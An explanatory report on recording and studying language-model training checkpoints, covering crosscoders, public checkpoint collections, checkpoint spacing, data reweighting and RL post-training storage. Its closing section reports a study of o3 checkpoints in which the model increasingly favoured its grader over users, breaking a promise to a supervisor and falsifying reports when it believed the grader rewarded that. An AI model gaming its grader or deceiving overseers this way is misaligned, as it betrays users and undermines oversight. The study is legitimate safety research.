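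Suppose Microsoft trained a similar crosscoder for one layer of MAI-Base-1, with 131,072 features, the number *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used to compare two models. With 32 checkpoints, the activations would fill about 420 terabytes and the computation would add 0.02% to the training budget, or about $3,300. With a thousand checkpoints, the activations would fill 13 petabytes, and the crosscoder would have 2.1 trillion parameters, over twice as many as MAI-Base-1. Bayazit and colleagues suggest processing each checkpoint separately and adding up the results, which would reduce the memory needed. For now, crosscoders are practical for comparing a few dozen checkpoints but not for tracking a run step by step.

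### What the studies of pretraining found

The main studies nearly all rely on Pythia, because it has 154 public checkpoints, many of them from early in training.

| Study | Models | Checkpoints | Source of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, about 1 billion parameters each | 2 or 3 at a time | Middle-layer activations on 400 million tokens |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | 32 | Middle-layer activations on 800 million tokens |
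| He and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B; OLMo-2-7B | 32 | Readout weights |
| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 410M | 7 | Activations from four layers, with a separate dictionary for each layer and checkpoint |

Bayazit and colleagues studied how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer at each checkpoint. The important features detected particular word fragments early in training, while later ones responded to broader categories, such as plural nouns for people. New features continued to form between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had stopped improving. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features shared across several languages replaced some that had served only one. This happened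 more among languages written in Latin script than for Arabic or Hindi.

Ge and colleagues found two main groups of features: those that existed at random initialisation and gradually faded, and those that began to form around step 1,000. Most features also changed direction sharply around that step. Until then, the models had mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur. Features that depend on the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would correspond to roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia, so when an ability seems to appear depends partly on whether researchers look for a head or a feature.

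He et al. fitted a crosscoder directly to the readout weights, a method that needs no text or activations. In Pythia, the readout changed most between about steps 500 and 1,600, around 1% of the way through training. OLMo-2-7B's readout changed most at a similar stage, but that result was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The readout is also small enough to save often. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, MAI-Base-1's readout would take up 3.3 gigabytes, and storing a copy from every step would cost about $15,000 a month.

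Stecher and colleagues report that features appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. But their later checkpoints are up to 40,000 steps apart, so they would have missed any feature that appeared and disappeared between two checkpoints. They also identified about 50 long-lasting features in each model, most already present by step 1,000. Removing those features from Pythia-160M raised its loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of shorter-lived ones, but the margins of error overlap. The difference was clearer in the 410-million-parameter model.

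All four studies find a lot of change near the start of training, and three of them find it in roughly the first 1,000 steps. This is fairly good evidence about Pythia, but the studies share the same few training runs. However, Ge and colleagues also saw the same two groups of features in a GPT-2 model and in Pythia models with other random seeds.

### How far to trust the dictionaries

To test whether decoder norms track a feature's strength, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes made fewer errors where the norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87 between norm and error.

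A crosscoder can split one concept into several features that replace one another during training. Ge and colleagues found three such features for repeated text, and larger dictionaries produced more splits. To someone tracking only one of the three, an ability would seem to appear and vanish, although only its exact activation pattern had changed.

The choice of checkpoints can also affect the result. In He and colleagues' dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed, but the share fell to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, warns that training can make shared features look specific to one condition. As a control, it proposes training a second, "null" crosscoder with the same design and trusting the first only if it finds at least twice as many condition-specific features as the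 null one.

Dictionaries also leave out part of what the model computes, and that part might include what a safety researcher is looking for. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia-1B's middle-layer activations with reconstructions from their three-checkpoint crosscoder, the loss rose by 0.03 at the earliest checkpoint and 0.54 at the last.

### Questions that come later

The main weakness of in-run measurement is that researchers cannot go back to measure something they think of after the run. EleutherAI released Pythia's checkpoints in 2023, a year before crosscoders existed. If it had kept only the measurements that seemed useful at the time, none of these four studies could have used the model. An error in the measuring code would also be permanent, because nobody could run a corrected version on the discarded weights.

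For LensLapse, a web tool for viewing a model's predictions layer by layer, Okada and colleagues stored the results for 16 prompts (26 for multilingual models) at up to 38 checkpoints. These results load in under a second without the model's weights, but any other prompt requires the model itself at every checkpoint.

Heavily compressed weights may not be an adequate substitute for full-precision ones. Okada and colleagues rounded Pythia-70M's weights to 8 bits and compared its top predictions with those of the full-precision model. At the final layer, the predictions matched 88% to 95% of the time at step 8,000, but only 52% to 71% at the end of training. With 16-bit weights, they always matched.

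Storing a thousand weights-only checkpoints of MAI-Base-1 would cost $38,000 a month, so a developer can keep both weights and measurements. The two work best together if the checkpoints are saved close to the changes that the measurements detect.

### Saving when a signal changes

A developer could use a measurement that takes little compute to decide when to save a full checkpoint. The training program might compare each new reading with the average and spread of recent ones, and save when the difference passes a threshold. Bau Lab, a research group that teaches a course on neural mechanisms, similarly advises students to concentrate their analysis on key transitions instead of running every test on every checkpoint.

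An alarm can go off only after a change has begun, so the system also needs a temporary store of recent checkpoints. For MAI-Base-1, keeping the last ten full checkpoints at intervals of 100 steps would take 115 terabytes and cover the previous two hours. This would require writing about 16 gigabytes per second, less than half the average rate of Lablup's cluster during its saves. When an alarm went off, the system would permanently keep one checkpoint from before the change and one from after it, so that researchers could replay the steps between them. A hundred alarms would leave 2.3 petabytes, which would cost $46,000 a month to store.

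False alarms could make this much more expensive. If the system checked 20,000 components at every step, and each reading had a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold by accident, it would raise about 4,500 false alarms during the run. Keeping even one full checkpoint for each would cost about $1 million a month. Requiring a change to last for several readings would remove many of these false alarms, and the two-hour store would leave time to wait for those readings.

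The evidence on which signals to use is mostly indirect. Simple measures of movement in Pythia's readout peaked at or before step 512, just before the main period of change that He and colleagues found, so they might have worked well as an alarm. The shift that Conjecture observed in the attention weights came at about step 20,000, long after most features had turned. An alarm based on test accuracy would have detected the jump in Pythia-1B's grammar performance but missed the features that formed after accuracy levelled off.

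These comparisons all use hindsight. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and activations over the whole run, whereas an alarm running during training would have only the data up to that point. LayerCheck does select what to save during training, but its tests didn't measure whether the saved layers captured anything of interest.

Gensyn's Open-1B run would suit a proper test of an alarm that selects checkpoints, since it has a checkpoint every 100 steps and allows exact replay. Researchers could run the alarm on the logged signals in order, without access to later readings, and use it to select a fixed number of checkpoints. They could then take the same number of evenly spaced checkpoints and count how often each set included one from shortly before a known circuit began to form.

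## Saving fewer checkpoints and studying smaller models

Without a reliable alarm, a developer has to decide before training which checkpoints to keep. Public checkpoint collections show how others have made that choice. Researchers also use these collections to look for patterns in small models that might hold in large ones.

### Public checkpoint collections

Pythia, the best-known collection of training checkpoints, has 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. As Okada and colleagues note, the models train on their data in the same order, so researchers can compare models of different sizes at the same point in the data. The LLM360 project's Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, has 360 checkpoints, about one for every 3.5 billion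 tokens.

The newest collection is Olmicro, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released on 30 November 2026 to bring Pythia's approach to more modern models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a total of 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2 saved most checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and used wider gaps of 5,000 steps only when extending the four smaller models to longer texts. It also released the data, code and logs.

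*SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) provides the best records for replay. The team released 386 full checkpoints, each with the optimizer state and the position in the data, from runs at four model sizes. Their code can regenerate the data order from a seed and list the documents used to train any checkpoint. After a warm-up, they kept the learning rate constant, so later checkpoints differ only in the data the model has read. The main models learn to recover a whole passage from noise instead of predicting the next token, but each of the three smaller sizes also has a conventional next-token model trained on the same data.

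Checkpoints are also available for larger models. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists intermediate checkpoints, data and training logs for Ai2's 7- and 32-billion-parameter models of November 2025. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with checkpoints from every major stage, including reinforcement learning, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also offers "major intermediate checkpoints". Checkpoints from the major stages let researchers compare one stage with the next, but they don't show when something formed within a stage.

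| Collection | Parameters | When checkpoints were saved | Largest checkpoint | Also released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | Powers of two to step 512, then every 1,000 steps | 24 GB | Data order |
| Amber | 7 billion | Every 3.5 billion tokens | 14 GB | Data, in order |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | During training | 64 GB | Data, code, logs |
| SwaFlow | 0.2 to 3.7 billion | Every 40 billion tokens | 45 GB | Optimizer state, data order, code |
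| Instella-MoE | 16 billion (2.8 billion active) | Every major stage | 32 GB | Data mixtures, code, settings |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Mostly every 1,000 steps | 5 GB | Data, code, logs |

The sizes assume two bytes per parameter, or 12 bytes for SwaFlow's full checkpoints. On the same assumptions, all of Pythia takes up about 15 terabytes. Pythia, Amber, SwaFlow and Olmicro together take up no more than about 36 terabytes, the size of 19 weights-only checkpoints of MAI-Base-1.

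All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. Kimi K3 has nearly 90 times as many parameters as the larger Olmo 3. The gap may narrow. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (2026) presents training software designed for mixture-of-experts models with up to about a trillion parameters, and says the next Olmo models will use it.

### Spacing the checkpoints

Pythia's early schedule is logarithmic, with each checkpoint at twice the step number of the one before. This works well if changes take longer the later they begin. A doubling schedule always saves at least one checkpoint during a change that starts at step t and ends at step 2t. An evenly spaced schedule can guarantee a checkpoint during every change only if its interval is shorter than the briefest change, and it has to keep that interval for the whole run.

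Induction heads are a good test because Olsson and colleagues saw them form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. MAI-Base-1's batches hold 134 million tokens, so if induction heads formed at the same token counts in that model, they would form between steps 19 and 37.

| Schedule for MAI-Base-1 | Checkpoints | Weights | Checkpoints inside the window | Gap near the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
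| Every 1,000 steps | 225 | 430 TB | 0 | 1,000 steps |
| Doubling | 20 | 38 TB | 1 | 93,000 steps |
| Each 10% later than the last | about 115 | 220 TB | 7 | 20,000 steps |
| Each 1% later than the last | about 875 | 1.7 PB | 19 | 2,200 steps |

At the prices used earlier, the 10% schedule would cost about $4,400 a month to store and the 1% schedule about $34,000.

A single checkpoint inside a window shows that a structure has formed, but not the order in which its parts appeared. Induction heads rely on heads in an earlier layer that attend to the previous token. In Pythia, only the checkpoint at step 2,000 falls inside the window. If both kinds of head appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, Pythia's checkpoints could not show which came first. SwaFlow has no trained checkpoint in the window, because its first comes at 40 billion tokens. Ai2 has published a separate set of early checkpoints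 for one of its older models in *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*.

Logarithmic spacing is weakest late in training, when the gaps between checkpoints are largest. With the 10% schedule, the last two checkpoints of MAI-Base-1 would be 2.7 trillion tokens apart. A model can also change its answer and change back between two checkpoints. With only the checkpoints from step 8,000 and the end of training, Okada and colleagues would have concluded that Pythia-70M kept "Tokyo" as its top answer throughout.

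A developer could therefore save checkpoints on a logarithmic schedule early in training and at even intervals later, and add a few around planned changes, such as a new data mixture or the start of learning-rate decay.

Even with well-placed checkpoints, the choice of statistical method can shift the estimated step of a transition by thousands. For *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words. Saving every step would have taken too much storage, so they saved checkpoints at intervals, more often early in training. They tested the model on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast and used two statistical methods to find when it began to separate good sentences from bad ones. For nine contrasts that the model learned late, one method put this at step 20,367 on average and the other at step 6,994, in a run of 30,800 steps. Uneven spacing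 may add to the disagreement, because one of the methods compares averages over the checkpoints before and after each candidate step and weights every checkpoint equally, so the early period counts for more than its share of training.

One reason to save early checkpoints is that, in 24 of the same study's 67 contrasts, the model came to prefer the ungrammatical sentences early in training and still preferred them at the end.

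### Inferring the missing checkpoints

If weights moved smoothly, researchers could save few checkpoints and calculate the rest. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested how far recent weight movement predicts later movement. For language models, they used checkpoints 1,000 steps apart from Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At each of 123 points in training, they compared the weight changes over each of the last five intervals with the total change over the next five.

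One test measured the share of weights that kept moving in the same direction, which would be 50% by chance. In the large weight matrices of Pythia-70M, which hold most of its parameters, the share soon fell below 50%, so weights were slightly more likely to reverse than to continue. Another test measured how much of the future movement lay outside the directions of the last five movements. Biases and normalisation weights were more predictable, but they make up a tiny part of the model.

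In about 6% of the measurements within the large matrices, the researchers found what they call "predictable pockets", groups of weights whose later movement stayed unusually close to their recent directions. Most pockets were temporary and appeared in different places as training went on. A program that reconstructed only the predictable weights would therefore have to keep identifying them, and would still lack nearly all of the model.

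Wang, Tang and Qi tested predicting later checkpoints from earlier ones. Filling a gap between checkpoints should be easier, because the checkpoint after it is also known, but a simple calculation suggests it would still be too hard. Suppose the weights make k movements of size s in unrelated directions between two checkpoints. The checkpoints are then about s√k apart, and halfway through the movements the weights are about (s√k)/2 from the midpoint of the straight line between them. Using that midpoint as the estimate would give an error of about half the distance between the checkpoints, and halving the gap would reduce the error by only about 30%. If movements tend to reverse, the error is even larger relative to the distance between the checkpoints.

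An average of two checkpoints may also behave differently from any model that existed between them. Oba and colleagues averaged the saved weights of their largest model and raised its mean score on six multiple-choice tests from 41.8% to 43.4%. The averaged model's score is a misleading guide to what the original model could do at a particular step.

The study covers small models, one checkpoint spacing for language models, and fairly simple prediction methods. A more elaborate method might do better, and consecutive steps may be more predictable than checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. For now, the only reliable way to recover a skipped state is to replay training from a full checkpoint.

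### Steering development through the data

Studying small models is most useful if the findings also hold for large ones. The most ambitious test so far of whether they do uses patterning, which changes what a model learns by giving some training examples more weight than others.

Patterning runs susceptibilities in reverse. Researchers put them in a table, χ, with a row for each property they measure and a column for each training example. For small changes,

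change in the properties ≈ χ × change in the data weights.

Researchers choose the change they want in the properties and solve for the data weights. Many solutions usually exist, so they use a standard tool called the pseudo-inverse to find the one that alters the data least.

Wang and Murfet (2026) first tried this in *Patterning*, on a transformer with 3 million parameters. They used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, such as the later appearances of a rare biological term. They then trained new models with those tokens removed from the loss, left at their usual weight, or given two or four times that weight. When the tokens were removed, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Extra weight made the heads form sooner, and models trained with four times the usual weight often had three induction heads instead of one or two.

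### The reward-model experiment

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a practical problem in a much larger model. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. It learns from pairs of answers in which people chose the one they preferred. Since people often choose the longer answer, reward models tend to give higher scores for length and formatting even when the content is wrong.

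The researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 9B as a reward model on 74,508 such pairs. They tested it on RM-Bench, in which a model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer that vary in style. On the Easy split, the correct answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one. On Normal, the styles match, and on Hard, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. The original model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, where guessing would give 50%.

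To find better data weights, the researchers:

- sampled weight settings around the trained model with SGLD, in four chains of 100 draws each
- measured how the loss on every training pair varied with the loss on each RM-Bench split
- set a target that raised the loss on Easy and lowered it on Normal and Hard
- solved for the weight of each pair
- trained the original Gemma model again on the reweighted data.

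About 5% of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

Averaged over five random seeds, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points to 56.6%. Accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points, and the overall score barely changed. The model therefore relied less on style but did not judge answers better overall. Hard accuracy rose by 36.0 points on chat questions but only 0.3 on code.

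The most serious side effect was a 44.1-point drop in Easy accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The researchers looked at the data weights and found that the method had reduced the influence of 2,112 pairs in which people had preferred a much longer answer to a short refusal. When they restored the normal weight of those pairs and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained. Developmental researchers hope to trace more serious failures to particular data and test their explanations in the same way.

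A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, avoided most of that side effect. It raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and the overall score by 1.7, but lowered the score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check, because they consulted it when choosing their settings. The theory behind the intervention covers only small changes to the data, and this change was larger. The researchers therefore used the theory to choose the direction of the change and searched over settings to choose its size.

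The sampling used tight localization and RMSProp scaling, unlike the tests in which SGLD failed on Pythia-1B. Better data weights are indirect evidence that these samples carried useful information, but they don't show that the samples came from the intended distribution. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, or $8,000 at $4 per hour. SteerRM suppresses formatting features while the reward model runs and needs no retraining. It raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points on another model.

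### What carried over to other models

The researchers then used the 9B model's data weights to train three other models, without computing any new susceptibilities.

| Model | Hard, before | Hard, after | Change on Hard | Change on Easy | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 ± 1.2 | −14.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5% | 57.6% | +16.0 ± 1.0 | −17.7 | −3.2 |
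| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3% | 57.9% | +13.6 ± 0.8 | −16.0 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 49.4% | +2.8 ± 1.6 | −2.1 | −0.6 |

The ranges are standard errors over five seeds. The weights worked almost equally well throughout the Gemma family. For Llama, the gain was less than two standard errors, so the true effect could be close to zero. Llama is about the same size as the 9B model, so something other than size must explain the difference. Its architecture and pretraining both differ from Gemma's, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

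The result is encouraging for developers, who often train models of several sizes in one family, because they could compute data weights on a small model and reuse them on a larger one. But the experiment's only transfer to a larger model was from 9 to 27 billion parameters, a factor of three. MAI-Base-1 is 36 times as large as the 27B model and has a mixture-of-experts design, which the experiment did not include.

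The experiment also compared only final scores, so it did not show that the three Gemma models developed the same internal structure, or did so at the same stage. All three had already finished pretraining, and their additional training on preference pairs lasted at most about 1,200 steps. The data weights may have transferred mainly because they describe the data. If many pairs teach a preference for length, reducing their influence should help any similar model. That would be useful for correcting biases, but it would provide little evidence about whether a small model's development predicts a large one's.

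### Where small models mislead

Some abilities don't appear in small models at all. Okada and colleagues compared Pythia models with 14, 70 and 160 million parameters on a prompt whose correct continuation was "Paris". Only the largest learned the answer, and its confidence in it later declined. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which compares the order in which models acquire abilities, left out every Pythia model below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. Even Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, according to Ai2. Researchers therefore can't use these models to study how the abilities needed for a good MMLU score develop.

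Steady improvement on one measure also doesn't guarantee improvement on another. In SwaFlow's main runs, larger models had lower loss and generated better text, but multiple-choice accuracy was at chance for all sizes. The standard training method never showed the models a clean prompt followed by a noisy answer. A short extra training stage with such examples raised the scores, and larger models gained more. Someone extrapolating from the main runs would have expected size to make no difference to multiple-choice accuracy.

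Training a small model for longer may not make it resemble a larger one. Oba and colleagues measured how much information about each word in a noisy passage a model needed to match the accuracy of its conventional counterpart. Larger models needed less information, but longer training hardly changed the amount.

Random seeds add another difficulty, because small models trained on the same examples can learn different rules. Wang and Murfet trained 100 small models to recognise correctly nested brackets, using ten starting seeds and ten data orders. The training examples fitted two rules, checking that the brackets nest properly or just counting whether equal numbers open and close. Models could learn either rule perfectly well, and the researchers needed new examples to tell which one a model had learned. Most models learned to count, but some learned to check nesting. When the researchers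 added examples that made the nesting rule harder to learn, all 100 models learned to count. Adding a different kind of example moved more models towards nesting. The researchers had expected these examples to make counting harder, but they made nesting easier instead.

A small model trained once could therefore learn a different mechanism from a large model, even if the same mechanisms were available to both. This matters for safety because models that perform equally well in training can behave differently afterwards.

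The timing of a change is also hard to transfer to a larger model, because researchers can measure training in steps, tokens or fractions of a run. The main change that He and colleagues found in Pythia's readout ended around step 1,600, when the model had trained on about 3.4 billion tokens and completed 1.1% of its training. In MAI-Base-1, the change would end at step 25 if its timing depended on tokens, step 1,600 if it depended on steps, and step 2,500 if it depended on the fraction of training completed. Researchers can't tell which of these rules is right from small models that were all trained with the same batch size and training length.

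*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) provides some evidence that different models go through similar phases during training, based on the probabilities they assign to words. But these broad phases could be consistent even if models form individual circuits or learn individual facts in a different order.

### Predicting a large run in advance

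In a simple version of the test that developmental researchers need, Ai2 fitted a line to the average benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models. The line predicted the score of the 2.7-billion-parameter model to within 0.3 points. This is a good result, but the test covered only a final average over many tasks and a model only twice the size of the next largest.

A comparable test of development would require researchers to publish a prediction before they examined the larger model. They would have to say which structure or ability will form, how they will measure it, and when it will form, in a unit such as tokens. They would also have to give a range for the timing, based on several seeds at each size, and specify what result would prove the prediction wrong. Otherwise, someone could look through a large model's checkpoints, find a change that roughly resembles one in a small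 model, and count it as a success.

The range grows quickly with distance. Suppose the logarithm of an event's timing follows a straight line against the logarithm of model size. A line fitted to n small models then has a standard prediction error of

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²),

where s is the typical scatter around the line, x is the logarithm of each small model's size, x̄ is the average of those values, and x₀ is the value for the large model.

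With the four smaller Olmicro models and a scatter of 10%, the 95% range for the 2.7-billion-parameter model would run from half the predicted value to twice that value. For a model the size of MAI-Base-1, it would run from one-twelfth of the prediction to 12 times the prediction. That factor of 12 would fall to about four if active parameters are the right measure of size for a mixture-of-experts model, but nobody has established which measure applies. The formula also assumes that the line stays straight over a range hundreds of times wider than the range of model sizes used to fit it.

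Training models at more sizes and with more random seeds would help, and small runs don't take much compute. Ai2 trained its smallest Olmicro model in about a day on eight processors, which would cost roughly $770 at $4 per processor-hour. Repeating that run with ten seeds would cost less than $8,000. Researchers could then test predictions from the small models on larger Olmo models before applying them to a frontier run.

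Even a rough prediction of when a structure will form during training would help a developer choose which checkpoints to save. Saving checkpoints from one-twelfth of the predicted point in training to 12 times that point, each 10% later than the last, would take about 53 copies of MAI-Base-1's weights and cost about $2,000 a month to store. Predicting whether a structure will form at all, or which of two mechanisms a model will learn, is much harder. If small training runs have different outcomes, a developer can at best use them to estimate the odds of each outcome in its largest model. If it trains that model only once, it would still have to examine the model directly to see which outcome occurred.

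## Post-training: fewer steps and the behaviours that matter most

Recording every step takes much less compute and storage in post-training than in pretraining, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) update the weights hundreds or thousands of times rather than hundreds of thousands. Post-training is also when developers do most to shape how a model behaves.

### Fewer, slower steps

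Supervised fine-tuning takes few steps because it uses small sets of chosen examples. The reward-model experiment in the previous section needed at most about 1,200 steps. Developers seldom publish step counts for RL on their largest models, but DeepSeek reported 10,400 for R1-Zero, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model of January 2025. Saving its weights at every step would take about 14 petabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 3% of the total for pretraining MAI-Base-1.

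Smaller runs can be much shorter. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model for only 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, and its results on alignment benchmarks improved. A behaviour can also change within a few dozen steps. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose outputs suddenly lost their variety at step 30. It also describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Methods designed for longer runs may need new settings. For example, LayerCheck starts choosing which layers to save only after 200 steps, according to Sun and colleagues.

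RL steps are slow because the model has to generate its own training text. Yao and He trained their 125-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. In each attempt, called a rollout, the model read code, ran commands and edited files over many turns. A batch held about 1,024 rollouts and up to 39 million tokens. That is fewer tokens than MAI-Base-1's 134 million, but a step took 22.4 minutes on average. Eight processors trained the model while 24 others generated text.

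The table compares this run with MAI-Base-1's pretraining, using the same assumed prices as before. The last two rows show how long a developer could store a step's checkpoint before storing it had cost as much as running the step.

| | MAI-Base-1 pretraining | Yao and He's RL run |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 7.4 seconds | 22.4 minutes |
| Processor cost per step | $76 | $48 |
| Weights-only checkpoint | 1.92 TB | 0.225 TB |
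| Full checkpoint | 11.5 TB | 0.923 TB |
| Storage time for the price of a step, weights only | 2 months | 11 months |
| Storage time for the price of a step, full checkpoint | 10 days | 2.6 months |

Write speed is hardly a constraint. With steps of this length, saving a full AdamW checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model at every step would require writing about 9 gigabytes per second, less than a quarter of the speed Lablup measured on a cluster with 480 processors.

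RL systems already copy the weights at every step, because the processors that generate text need the latest version. Yao and He's system sent about 260 gigabytes after each step, which took 18.6 seconds on average. Saving a full checkpoint held up training for about 70 seconds, and saving the weights separately for later use initially held it up for another 236 seconds. Yao and He cut the 236 seconds to 32 by keeping some of the layers gathered for the transfer after each step and writing them to disk in the background.

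Their system saved both kinds of checkpoint every 15 steps. Saving both at every step would have slowed the run by about 8%, and saving only the weights would have slowed it by 2.4%. The full checkpoints went to the training machine's own disks, so a developer who wanted to keep them would also have to copy them elsewhere.

### Storing the transcripts

To explain an RL update, researchers need not only the weights but also the transcripts, the score each one received, and the probability the model gave each token when writing it. At four bytes per token and four per probability, a batch of 39 million tokens takes up 0.3 gigabytes.

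For a mixture-of-experts model, researchers also need a record of which experts processed each token. This record takes up 960 bytes per token, or 37 gigabytes per batch, over a hundred times as much as the text and probabilities.

Saved transcripts make replay much cheaper because researchers don't have to generate them again. In Yao and He's run, repeating the training work for one step would cost about $9, compared with $48 for the original step. With a checkpoint every 15 steps, reaching any step in between would cost at most $126. Yao and He report that training resumed from a saved checkpoint reproduced the next step of the live run.

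The log also has to record which version of the weights generated each part of a transcript. Generation continues while the training processors work on the previous batch, pausing only to load new weights. A long transcript can therefore begin under one version and end under the next, and a researcher who assigned all of it to a single checkpoint could misjudge when a behaviour appeared.

Transcripts that the trainer filters out are also worth keeping. Many RL methods compare several answers to the same prompt and make the higher-scoring ones more likely, so a group of answers with the same score gives no training signal. Mainly for this reason, Yao and He's system collected an average of 1,393 rollouts per step but trained on 1,026. The unused rollouts still show how the model behaved, so omitting them would bias any count of how often it did something.

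### When few stored values change

About 99% of two-byte weights stay the same from one RL step to the next (see the section on compression). If this holds for a model with a trillion parameters, BitSnap's method, which uses a one-bit mark for every weight, would need 145 gigabytes per step. A more efficient code could record the positions of the 10 billion changed weights in about 10 gigabytes. Their new values would take another 20 gigabytes, for a total of about 30.

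| Record of every step | One step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Monthly cost for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdamW checkpoint | 12 TB | 12 PB | 120 PB | $240,000 |
| Four-byte master copy | 4 TB | 4 PB | 40 PB | $80,000 |
| Two-byte weights | 2 TB | 2 PB | 20 PB | $40,000 |
| Changes to the two-byte weights | 30 GB | 30 TB | 300 TB | $600 |
| Expert choices | 37 GB | 37 TB | 370 TB | $750 |
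| Text and token probabilities | 0.3 GB | 0.3 TB | 3 TB | $6 |

A developer could therefore keep the two-byte weights from every step of a 1,000-step run, along with all the transcripts and expert choices, for less than $1,400 a month. Higher learning rates would change more values, which would take more space to store.

Two-byte weights record RL better than their coarseness suggests. Yao and He's system generated text with two-byte weights, so storing those weights losslessly would preserve the model that produced the transcripts, but not the smaller changes to the master copy. At a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in RL, recording those changes exactly would take about ten bits per weight, or 1.25 terabytes per step. Storing a thousand steps would then cost $25,000 a month.

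The weight updates may also be simple enough to summarise. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examines eight models trained with seven algorithms. It finds that a rank-1 part of each weight matrix's update recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. This part can be stored as two short lists of numbers. It also changes almost linearly during training, so the researchers could predict the final update from an early stretch of the run.

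If this holds more widely, RL checkpoints would be far easier to interpolate than the pretraining checkpoints in the previous section. But the 99% figure applies only to reasoning scores. A side effect such as a tendency to deceive could depend on the part of the update that the summary leaves out, so safety researchers would have to test that separately.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The clearest example of what intermediate checkpoints can show about a frontier model comes from OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied four checkpoints from one RL run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The study examined whether the model was learning to aim for high scores from the program that grades its answers, instead of doing what its users or developers wanted.

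The two motives lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that taught opposite facts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and the users preferred its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure was

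grader gap = how often the first copy used the style − how often the second copy used it.

The gap would be negative for a model that follows its users and positive for one that follows its grader. If the documents only made the style more familiar, both copies would use it more and the gap would barely change.

The team tested three coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This required 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint, or 144 in total. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

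They then tested honesty on the early and late checkpoints. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish the work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

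A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. By the later checkpoint, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

On two of the four main coding tests, the growth was smaller and inconsistent. The growth might also have occurred because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents or recalling them during longer reasoning, but Højmark and colleagues found that these explanations did not account for the results. They also tried the method on models they had trained to favour a known authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of four tests it indicated that a model trained to please users slightly preferred the grader.

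Four checkpoints can establish a trend, but they can't show whether the change was gradual or happened within a few steps. They also can't show which tasks or rewards caused it, because each checkpoint reflects everything the model has learned since the previous one. All four came from a single run, and another run with the same settings might have developed differently.

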